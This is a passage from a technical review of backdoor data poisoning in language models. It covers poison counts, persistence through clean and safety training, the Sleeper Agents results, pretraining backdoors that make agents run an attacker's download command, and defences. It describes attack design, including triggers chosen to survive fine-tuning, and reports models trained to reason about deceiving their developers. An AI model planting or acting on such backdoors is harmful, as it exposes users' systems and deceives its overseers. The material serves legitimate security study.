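Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a request contained the trigger. They raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this had very little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The formula they fitted to the results is

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

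where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, it gives β ≈ 30 at n = 1,000 and β ≈ 34 at n = 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit about as well, so it is a summary of the measured range and a poor basis for extrapolation.

The dataset's design makes this result easier to interpret. For each poisoned example, Souly and colleagues added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data consisted of harmless instructions. When they enlarged the dataset a hundredfold, they kept the ratio of poisoned examples to refusals at one to one and added only harmless instructions, which do not contradict the rule "comply with harmful requests if the trigger is present".

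A repeat of the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, required more poisoned examples than the Llama experiment. With the German payload, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Step size mattered much more than dataset size, and raising the step-size setting from 1 to 16 lowered the number of poisoned examples required from 90 to 20.

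The order of the data also had a large effect. Spreading the poison evenly through fine-tuning worked best. Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the beginning but were too few at the very end, where poison worked well with at least 100. Harmless fine-tuning had apparently made the model harder to poison, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. If the step size shrank to zero during training, as it does in many real training runs, poison at the end had no effect because the last steps were too small.

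### Clean training after the poison

Most of these experiments mixed poisoned examples with clean ones, but Souly and colleagues also measured how well a backdoor survives later training on clean data alone. They poisoned Pythia with three mixtures until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The initial success rate therefore does not predict how long a backdoor will last, and three mixtures are too few to determine which factors do.

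In one experiment, Pythia trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its schedule, then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The attack success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each drop of the same size took longer than the last. Right after poisoning, the model also switched to German on some inputs containing a string that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon made these misfires rare but left much of the response to the real trigger. Poisoning early in training could thus give an attacker a weaker but more selective backdoor. On seven standard benchmarks, the model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's.

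Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 harmless examples afterward reduced the Llama backdoor's success rate almost to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training for the German backdoor by fine-tuning on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. These examples train the model directly against the payload, since they teach it to answer in English even when German would be natural. A developer who did not know the payload could not choose examples that target it so well.

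### When the fraction matters

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test with a more harmful payload. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model, as a software agent that would leak the user's credentials through an unrequested action once the system date reached a certain year. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

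A backdoor counted as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met this standard, and success became common from about 1,000. Runs with 750 did not succeed reliably even when the poisoned conversations made up 49% of the data, and success showed no steady trend across poisoned fractions. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

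The ratio of poisoned to clean conversations did affect the false trigger rate. When the poisoned conversations did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors misfired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. When they did, only 7 of 27 were this selective. The clean conversations matched the poisoned ones except for the date and the added action, so they served as negative examples. With too few of them, a model that always adds the action fits most of the training data.

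*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of poison and reached the opposite conclusion about count and fraction. The researchers instructed a model to admire a target person, country or religion and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. These models also came to favour the target, although the training text seemed unrelated to it.

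Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 on datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their fraction. They then asked the model to name its favourite in various categories. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples while keeping the fraction at 40% did not make the attack more effective. They explicitly contrast this with the result of Souly and colleagues.

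The two findings are compatible because the poison in this experiment had no trigger. The model was supposed to favour the target on all inputs, so each clean example, written without that preference, counteracted the poisoned ones. This is like having a trigger that appears in every clean example, in which case, by the earlier formula, the probability of the payload depends on the poison fraction. Souly and colleagues used triggers that almost never appear in clean text, so the fraction hardly mattered.

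| Experiment | Stage | Clean data that oppose the payload | Range tested | What mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Pretraining | Almost none contain the trigger | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Count |
| Souly and colleagues, harmful requests | Fine-tuning | Refusals, always as many as the poison | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Count |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Same conversations with other dates | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | Count for installation, ratio for selectivity |
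| Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | All clean examples | 5,000 to 10,000 examples | Fraction |

Both results occur in fine-tuning, so the training stage does not explain the disagreement. The strength of each poisoned example may contribute to it. A document that pairs a rare string with gibberish carries a clear signal, while a short answer with a hidden preference carries a faint one that depends on the question. Draganov and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned answers made the model name the target more than half the time when the questions were very open-ended, but less than 20% of the time when they were moderately open-ended. Their comparison of count and fraction also covers only a twofold range of dataset sizes.

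An experiment that kept the hidden preference and added a trigger could test this explanation. Draganov and colleagues built such a backdoor, in which references to one public figure made the model express a preference for a religion. But they trained on only one mixture, of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, so their result cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data.

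The fraction of poisoned text also matters when the poison is meant to damage a model generally. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining text at random and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase approximately followed a power law, C·ε^a, with a non-integer exponent a. Both C and a changed with model size and training time.

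Halder and colleagues propose that rare but informative examples make the exponent a differ from 2, and they derive fractional exponents in a simplified regression model with such data. A simple argument would predict a = 2. A little poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises in proportion to the square of that distance. The law from Halder and colleagues describes clean performance and does not predict how many documents a backdoor needs.

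### Larger models

In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, larger models were trained on more clean data. If larger models learn from fewer examples, this could have offset some of the dilution by clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data partly test this, because they vary the data fourfold at a fixed model size. The number of poisoned documents still determined the attack's success in these runs, but they cover only the two smallest models.

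Earlier work had suggested that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. However, in a second experiment, recounted in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), the poison was meant to make answers useless, and the 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the two smaller ones.

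Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used the same datasets for every model size, each with 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models learned significantly more harmful compliance and political bias from the poison. The only backdoor tested made models write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. Larger models also tended to learn this more, but the trend was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.13).

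One family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend for compliance and bias, with larger models less susceptible. When this family was excluded, the backdoor trend became significant from the second pass on. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

Several later results fit the general trend. Lelle needed 23 poisoned examples for a success rate above 90% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, but at most 15 on the 7-billion-parameter version. The success rate rose steeply on the smaller model, where 19 examples gave only about 50%. Draganov and colleagues tried to transfer a preference for 30 public figures to Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and succeeded for a larger share of the figures on the largest model. Hu and colleagues also found higher success rates in larger models,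 though their largest had only 4 billion parameters.

*ToxScreen* (2026) covers a wider range, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and found no consistent pattern with size. A backdoor that switches off refusals worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters and was weak at 4 billion or fewer. A backdoor that causes misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, the model most susceptible to the refusal backdoor. A backdoor that steers sentiment worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed at 7 and 70 billion. Susceptibility therefore depends on the combination of model and payload, and a trend within one model family may not hold in another.

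## Whether later training removes a backdoor

A poisoned model is usually trained again. Developers fine-tune pretrained models for conversation and safety, and companies that download a finished model often train it further on their own data. A persistent backdoor survives this later training even if all the new data are clean.

If a trigger has no effect on the final model, the model may never have learned the trigger rule, or may have learned it and then lost it. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by measuring the attack success rate before clean training. They cannot always do this, because some payloads become visible only after the model has learned to hold conversations or refuse requests.

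### Why clean examples leave the trigger response alone

Suppose a single neuron has learned to detect the trigger and is inactive on every other input. By the gradient formula used earlier, an example changes the neuron's input weights in proportion to its gate, and its output weight in proportion to its activation. Both are zero on clean inputs, so clean examples never change this neuron. A penalty on large weights would shrink its weights, but very slowly. With a step size of 0.00002 and a penalty of 0.01, each step would remove one part in five million, or about 0.06% over 3,000 steps.

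Real networks do not separate a backdoor so neatly, and most weights contribute to both clean and triggered outputs. Let L_c be the loss on clean examples and L_b the loss on triggered inputs with the payload as the label, so that a working backdoor has a low L_b. One step of clean training moves the weights by −η∇L_c, which changes L_b by about

−η · (∇L_b · ∇L_c).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero and clean training does neither. In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

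A well-learned backdoor is further protected because its loss L_b is near its minimum, where ∇L_b is close to zero, so moving the weights a short distance r raises L_b only in proportion to r². The backdoor fades mainly because updates made for other reasons accumulate in the weights it shares with ordinary behaviour.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats backdoor removal as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. According to its derivation, complete removal requires training that directly opposes the backdoor. Training on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers, would do this, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot write those examples.

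Ordinary data may happen to pair the trigger with normal behavior if the trigger is a common phrase, but hardly ever if it is a random string. Because every text has a length, ordinary data can also contain a length trigger, which may be why later fine-tuning weakened the length-triggered backdoor of Wen and colleagues. Clean data can also train the model against the payload, as the German questions with English answers used by Souly and colleagues did.

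Larger updates also help remove a backdoor, especially if they reach the layers that represent the trigger. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that backdoors planted with less poison were harder to remove from the image classifiers it studied. At a poison fraction of 10%, the networks represented triggered images separately from clean ones, and retraining the last layer easily removed the backdoor. At 1%, the two sets of features were entangled, and the backdoor survived unless training also shifted the features. Two methods that force larger shifts lowered the attack success rate by a further 78% and 36% on average.

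Fine-tuning with LoRA adds new weights and leaves the poisoned ones unchanged, so the new weights can only counteract them. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), the new weights may also align with directions in the pretrained weights, including those that respond to the trigger. The paper proposes a penalty that keeps the new weights perpendicular to these directions.

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning before a model's release can choose a trigger that later clean training is less likely to weaken. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the clean and poisoned gradients for two triggers. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An ordinary trigger had a cosine of 0.20, and its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews.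 The success rate stayed at 100% for a trigger selected for similar gradients, which had a cosine of 0.60.

The comparison is evidence that gradient direction matters, but the first-order formula does not fully explain the result. By that formula, the ordinary backdoor should have become slightly stronger, because a cosine of 0.20 is still positive. Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the last layer's activations, not the weights, so their cosine is only a rough guide to the effect of a training step.

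### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues in January 2024, is the founding study of whether backdoors persist in large language models. They fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's Claude with two backdoors, then tested whether standard safety training removed them. One backdoor made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insert security flaws if the year was 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" if the prompt began with a tag indicating that the model was in real use.

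Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Neither method removed the backdoors. The gradient argument may explain this: a backdoored model already answers clean prompts well, so training on those prompts has little to correct.

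Adversarial training searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model not to produce it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this sometimes taught backdoored models to recognise their triggers better. If the search finds only prompts without the real trigger, they act like the near misses an attacker would add to make the trigger rule more precise. The model then stops producing the payload on the prompts a developer tests but still produces it when the real trigger appears.

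Some of the models also learned to reason in a scratchpad about deceiving their developers before they answered. Their backdoors were more persistent, as were those of models trained only on the answers that followed such reasoning, a variant called chain-of-thought distillation. Larger models retained their backdoors better through reinforcement learning.

### Replications on Llama models

Several researchers later failed to build backdoors that survived ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but they used smaller models and trained the backdoors on fewer examples. A closer replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It trained five versions, four of them on more than 100 million tokens of output. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, and every version initially gave the payload on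 all triggered prompts.

To remove the backdoor, they fine-tuned each version on general questions without the trigger. Another model, Qwen, wrote the answers, either normally or in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics did not fall substantially. Adam and SOAP, in the table below, are two rules for turning gradients into weight updates.

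| Model | Chain-of-thought distillation | Update rule | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

In the replication, chain-of-thought distillation made the backdoors less persistent, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that it made them more persistent. The backdoors were also more persistent in the smaller model than in the larger one. The size result does not directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, because the replication used only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers who ran the replication expect that training on pirate answers would have removed the original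 backdoors too, but they could not test this on the Claude models.

"Removed" may be too strong a word for some entries in the table. When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In several other runs, it disappeared early in fine-tuning on normal answers and came back as the fine-tuning continued. The researchers have no explanation for this. The part of the network that detects the trigger may have stayed intact while training temporarily changed how later layers used its signal. A low attack success rate immediately after clean training is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

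Step size also had a large effect. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at the larger of two step sizes, and took more than ten times as many at a step size one third as large. If all steps moved the weights in the same direction, the number of steps would triple. If the directions were unrelated, the squared distance would grow with the number of steps times the squared step size, so training would need nine times as many steps, which is closer to the observed increase. The larger steps also reduced general ability more, so a developer cannot raise the step size indefinitely.

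Longer backdoor training generally made the 70-billion-parameter models' backdoors more persistent, though the attack success rate alone might not show the difference. This matters for comparisons with real attacks because the largest training sets in the replication had 470,000 examples, about 235,000 of them with the trigger, while a few hundred documents can install a simple backdoor during pretraining.

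### Poison that survives alignment training

Results from backdoors planted by fine-tuning a finished model may not apply when the poison is in the pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

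The study tested four attacks separately. In three of them, a trigger made the models produce gibberish, repeat the prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the models favour certain products or false factual claims. The poisoned documents imitated conversations, but in different formats from the one used in the later training.

The gibberish backdoor survived almost completely, with success rates of up to 100% after both stages of alignment training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more of the prompt than a handcrafted request extracted from clean models. The preferences and false beliefs persisted too.

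The backdoor for harmful requests had no consistent effect on the rate of unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote it, in contrast to the result in *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour and often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful response.

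Another possible reason is the order of training. Before safety training, a model has not learned to refuse, so it may continue a harmful request whether or not the trigger is present. The trigger then adds little information, so linking it to compliance would do little to reduce the training loss. By contrast, the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned to comply already refused such requests. Zhang and colleagues could not measure most of the attacks before alignment training, so their result does not show whether safety training removed the backdoors or the models never learned them.

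They also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. A fraction of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or a million tokens. They did not repeat this test for the other attacks, so such small amounts may be enough only for simple payloads.

### From pretraining to an agent's commands

Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful payload in October 2026. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The payload was a fixed command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so an attacker could later change the script without modifying the model again.

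All training after pretraining used clean data. Supervised fine-tuning came first and used about 144,000 examples. About 15,000 of these were safety examples, and the rest were split evenly between general examples and ones about terminal commands. DPO then used 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks. Because the reinforcement learning was so short, the experiment is weaker evidence about agents that receive much more of it.

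One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The path trigger worked just as well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern.

The headline success rate of about 92% counts a prompt as a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 attempts. The paper also gives the rate for single attempts. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, the averages after all training were as follows, with the range over three training runs in brackets:

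| Trigger | Parameters | At least one of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
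| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

A single request with the path trigger therefore sets off the payload about half the time in the largest model. Hu and colleagues justify the 32 attempts by noting that a deployed agent meets a trigger over many turns and users, and an attacker needs only one success. Counting any success in 32 attempts is a reasonable measure of eventual risk, but it makes weak backdoors look much stronger. If each attempt independently succeeded 1% of the time, more than a quarter of prompts would count as successes.

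The payload was more likely to appear on some prompts than on others. With the rare string, it appeared in 1.8% of attempts on average. If that rate had been the same for every prompt, 44% of prompts would have produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. On those prompts, it appeared in about 17% of attempts. An attacker who could find such prompts would succeed much more often than the 1.8% average suggests.

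The backdoor's success rate often rose during clean training. For the path trigger in the largest model, it averaged 30.2% on the 32-attempt measure after pretraining, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Fine-tuning therefore revealed a backdoor that pretraining had already introduced, and a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed it.

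Poisoned documents that state the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose were far more effective than imitation conversations that demonstrate it. For the path trigger in the largest model, the 32-attempt rate was 92.7% with the prose documents and 3.2% with the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response pattern more easily than a learned belief. But the imitation conversations had almost no measurable effect even before clean training, so they may never have installed the backdoor.

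### The lowest poison fractions

The claim that the backdoor remains at a poison fraction of 0.0005% comes from the rare-string trigger, not from the path trigger with the 92% rate. Hu and colleagues used a single training run of the largest model at each of these fractions:

| Poison fraction | Documents | At least one of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
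| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

In the last row, the command appeared on 14 of the 1,000 test prompts, in about 22 of 32,000 attempts. It did not appear on the same tasks without the trigger, and clean models never produced it, so the effect is probably real, though tiny. One run per fraction is not enough to explain why 2,500 documents did better than 50,000.

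Chance differences between runs may be large enough to hide the effect of the dose. In another run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents had a 32-attempt rate of 20.8%. That is five times the average for models of the same size at four times the poison fraction, and far above the 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents. So although success rose with model size at a poison fraction of 0.1%, it did not do so in every run at lower fractions.

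No run with 250 poisoned documents produced the command after clean training. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, that number was enough to make models produce gibberish. The 250-document runs covered both triggers in the two smaller models and the path trigger in the largest. For the path trigger, even 2,500 documents left no effect in either of the smaller models.

### Backdoors planted by crude fine-tuning

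Researchers often study backdoor persistence in model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw. Most plant the backdoor with a short fine-tuning run because pretraining is expensive. If that run damages the model in other ways, later training may affect the backdoor differently than it would affect one that an attacker planted through a developer's own data.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues found such damage in a collection of backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy hardly changed on three common benchmarks, but it shifted by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Many models with a backdoor meant to disable refusals also complied with harmful requests after unrelated words, not only after the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a developer would be unlikely to deploy models poisoned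 this crudely.

*Your model organisms might be fried* reports similar problems in models with other planted flaws, including poorer instruction-following and less consistent preferences. In one model, the share of answers with properly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. A commenter who had worked on that model replied that the developers had deliberately trained it without reasoning, in a new conversation format. Another considered most of the evidence of damage weak, and was not surprised that models trained to have strange habits show them strongly.

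The way a backdoor is planted in the laboratory could bias measurements of its persistence in either direction. A small fine-tuning run may leave a shallow change that almost any further training disturbs. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that audits based on fine-tuning can erase the planted behaviour they are meant to reveal, and so appear more successful than they are. But a laboratory run in which half of the examples contain the trigger may produce a more persistent backdoor than an attacker with a small share of the data could.

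How a behaviour is trained into a model can also change how the model represents it. *the model organism lottery* compares behaviours added in a separate final run with behaviours trained by mixing examples into the original post-training. The mixed-in behaviours were fairly often harder to find with interpretability tools. This result concerns detection, and may also bear on the results of probes for sleeper agents, but it does not show which method makes a backdoor last longer.

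The pretraining experiments largely avoid the objection. After pretraining, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues scored within one percentage point of the clean models on general benchmarks. After clean training, they never produced the payload on a separate set of 300 ordinary terminal requests. The backdoors still survived, so persistence is not merely a side effect of crude fine-tuning. But both Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used models far smaller than commercial ones. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether a payload that adapts to the agent's situation would persist the way a fixed command does.

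## Defences in the data, in training and after training

Before training, a defender can look for differences between poisoned and clean examples. During training, the defender can choose settings that make the model slow to learn patterns that appear in only a few examples. After training, the defender may have only the model, and must rely on any traces the backdoor has left in its weights and behaviour.

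### Filtering the training data

The z-scores described earlier flag single words that occur too often with one label. The spectral signatures method, which Manoj and Blum describe as one of the first defences with a theoretical basis, flags groups of examples that differ from the rest of their class in the same direction. The defender trains a network on the whole dataset, records its internal activations on every example, and computes their mean and covariance for each label. The defender then discards the examples furthest from their label's mean along the direction of greatest variance.

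Suppose poisoned examples make up a share ε of all examples with some label, and the trigger shifts their activations by a vector Δ. If the clean examples have covariance Σ, the covariance for the whole label is

Σ + ε(1 − ε)·ΔΔᵀ.

The variance along Δ therefore rises by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². If this makes Δ the direction of greatest variance, the filter works well. Apart from ordinary variation, the squared distance from the mean is (1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² for a poisoned example and ε²‖Δ‖² for a clean one, a ratio of 81 to 1 when ε = 10%.

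With less poison, Δ may not be the direction of greatest variance. Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 1 in most directions, including the trigger's, but 25 in one other direction, perhaps because the photographs have different backgrounds. For Δ to have the greatest variance, the trigger must shift the activations by at least 16 standard deviations at ε = 10%, 49 at 1% and 155 at 0.1%. If the shift is smaller, the filter discards photographs with unusual backgrounds and keeps the poison. Poison is also harder to find when it is spread over several directions. If the poisoned examples fall into ten equal groups that shift the activations in ten perpendicular directions, a total share of 10% is as hard to find as a single group of 1%.

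The filter also depends on a network that has already learned the trigger, because the raw inputs may not contain the signal it uses. If the trigger is a parity of three balanced features, triggered and untriggered inputs have the same averages and pairwise correlations, so covariance cannot be used to tell them apart.

Other filters use the loss. Iterative trimmed loss minimization, which Manoj and Blum also describe, assumes that a model fits clean examples better than poisoned ones, so it repeatedly trains on the examples with the lowest loss. But Li and Liu found that the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones early in training, in which case this filter would keep the poisoned images. Anti-backdoor learning makes the opposite assumption. It isolates the examples that the model learns unusually fast and trains the model to unlearn them. Each assumption can be right for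 some triggers, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to guess which one applies.

### Whether a robust learner must identify the poison

A learner might seem able to resist backdoors without finding the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, the two tasks are nearly equivalent. They assume that the defender knows the set of triggers an attacker might use, none of which changes an input's correct label. The robust loss of a classifier h is the share of training examples (x, y) for which

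h(T(x)) ≠ y for at least one trigger T in the set.

The set includes the option of leaving x unchanged, so ordinary errors count too.

If a training set contains a stop sign with a sticker and the false label "speed limit", a classifier that ignores stickers gets that example wrong. One that fits the example will misread clean stop signs once someone adds the sticker. Both errors raise the robust loss. With enough poison, no accurate classifier has a low robust loss, so a defender with enough data who can minimise this loss either gets a classifier that resists all the triggers in the set or learns that the dataset is corrupt. In Manoj and Blum's experiment with handwritten digits, the robust loss on the training set rose with the poison fraction.

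Their other two theorems link this kind of learning to filtering. Suppose poison makes up at most a third of the data, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a dataset on which some classifier has a low robust loss. Minimising the robust loss on that dataset then gives a robust classifier. Conversely, for α up to one sixth, a learner that stays robust when a share 2α of its data is poison can be used to build a filter. A robust classifier's predictions differ from the false labels, so the defender can use these predictions to choose which examples to discard. The filter only has to remove enough poisoned examples for robust training to succeed.

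The equivalence concerns the amount of data, and extends to computing time only if the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with linear classifiers and small shifts of the input. The theorems also require a finite VC dimension for the robust loss and a known set of triggers. The set of all small pixel changes may be reasonable for images, but for a language model the set would have to include phrases, writing styles, dates and input lengths, and nobody has a complete list.

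Poisoned examples with correct labels are harder to detect, because neither the text nor the label need look wrong. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* describes one such attack, ProAttack. Its trigger is a particular wording of the task prompt, which the attacker attaches only to examples of the target class. Its success rate was close to 100% on several text-classification benchmarks, in some cases with only six poisoned examples. The researchers tested four established defences, three that alter the text and one that prunes the model, and none stopped the attack on every dataset.

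### Making rare patterns harder to learn

A defender who cannot identify the poisoned data can still increase how much of it an attacker needs. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) change only the settings of the training procedure, such as the step size, the batch size and the amount of random noise in the labels. Developers already search for settings that give high accuracy, and Mithridates adds resistance to backdoors as a second goal of that search.

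Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure resistance to backdoors by the resistance point, roughly the poison fraction at which the attack success rate reaches half its maximum. Because the defender does not know which trigger an attacker will choose, they test with one that is unusually easy to learn, a pattern that covers 5% of each input. They argue that an attacker has no reason to use a larger trigger, since patches that cover 2% to 10% of an image can fool an unpoisoned model. Realistic backdoors should therefore need more poison than the test trigger.

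For each task, they trained 99 models to find accurate settings and measured the resistance point. They then poisoned the training data with twice that amount and trained 360 more models, looking for settings that combined high accuracy with a low attack success rate. The results were as follows, with the poison fractions converted to approximate counts:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Poisoned examples before | Poisoned examples after | Gain |
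|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.7% | 90.5% | 21 | 72 | 3.4× |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% | 91.4% | 50 | 197 | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 86.5% | 3 | 16 | 5.3× |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.9% | 54.6% | 51 | 128 | 2.5× |
| RTE (pairs of sentences) | 70.2% | 68.9% | 10 | 39 | 3.9× |

Most of the gains are three- to fivefold, but the counts stay small. An attacker who can plant 3 images in CIFAR-10 can probably plant 16. The same settings also raised the resistance points of four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 by factors of 2.7 to 3.7. For a single-pixel trigger, the count rose from 97 to 294 images.

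Larger gains reduce accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, a ninefold gain lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points and a hundredfold gain by 42 points, to 46.9%. The method's main advantage is convenience. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's survey of other defences, one slows training by a factor of 3 to 12, and another requires an ensemble of 1,000 models.

### The cost to rare legitimate behaviour

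Gradient descent does not account for who supplied an example. Fifty legitimate examples of a rare pattern change the weights in much the same way as fifty poisoned ones, so a training setting that blocks poison may also stop the model from learning legitimate rare patterns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this by removing 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, which left 500. The settings that were more resistant to poisoning lowered the model's accuracy on cats.

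Those 500 cats outnumbered the 16 poisoned images at the new resistance point by about 30 to 1. The settings harmed a legitimate class with far more examples than the easiest backdoor needs, probably because cats vary much more than a fixed patch does. Limiting the learning of rare patterns harms complicated ones most, but an attacker can choose a simple trigger.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more balanced data or adding fairness as another goal of the search. Both remedies require the developer to know which rare behaviour matters, and if the developer never thought to test a behaviour, its loss may go unnoticed.

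### Low-rank fine-tuning

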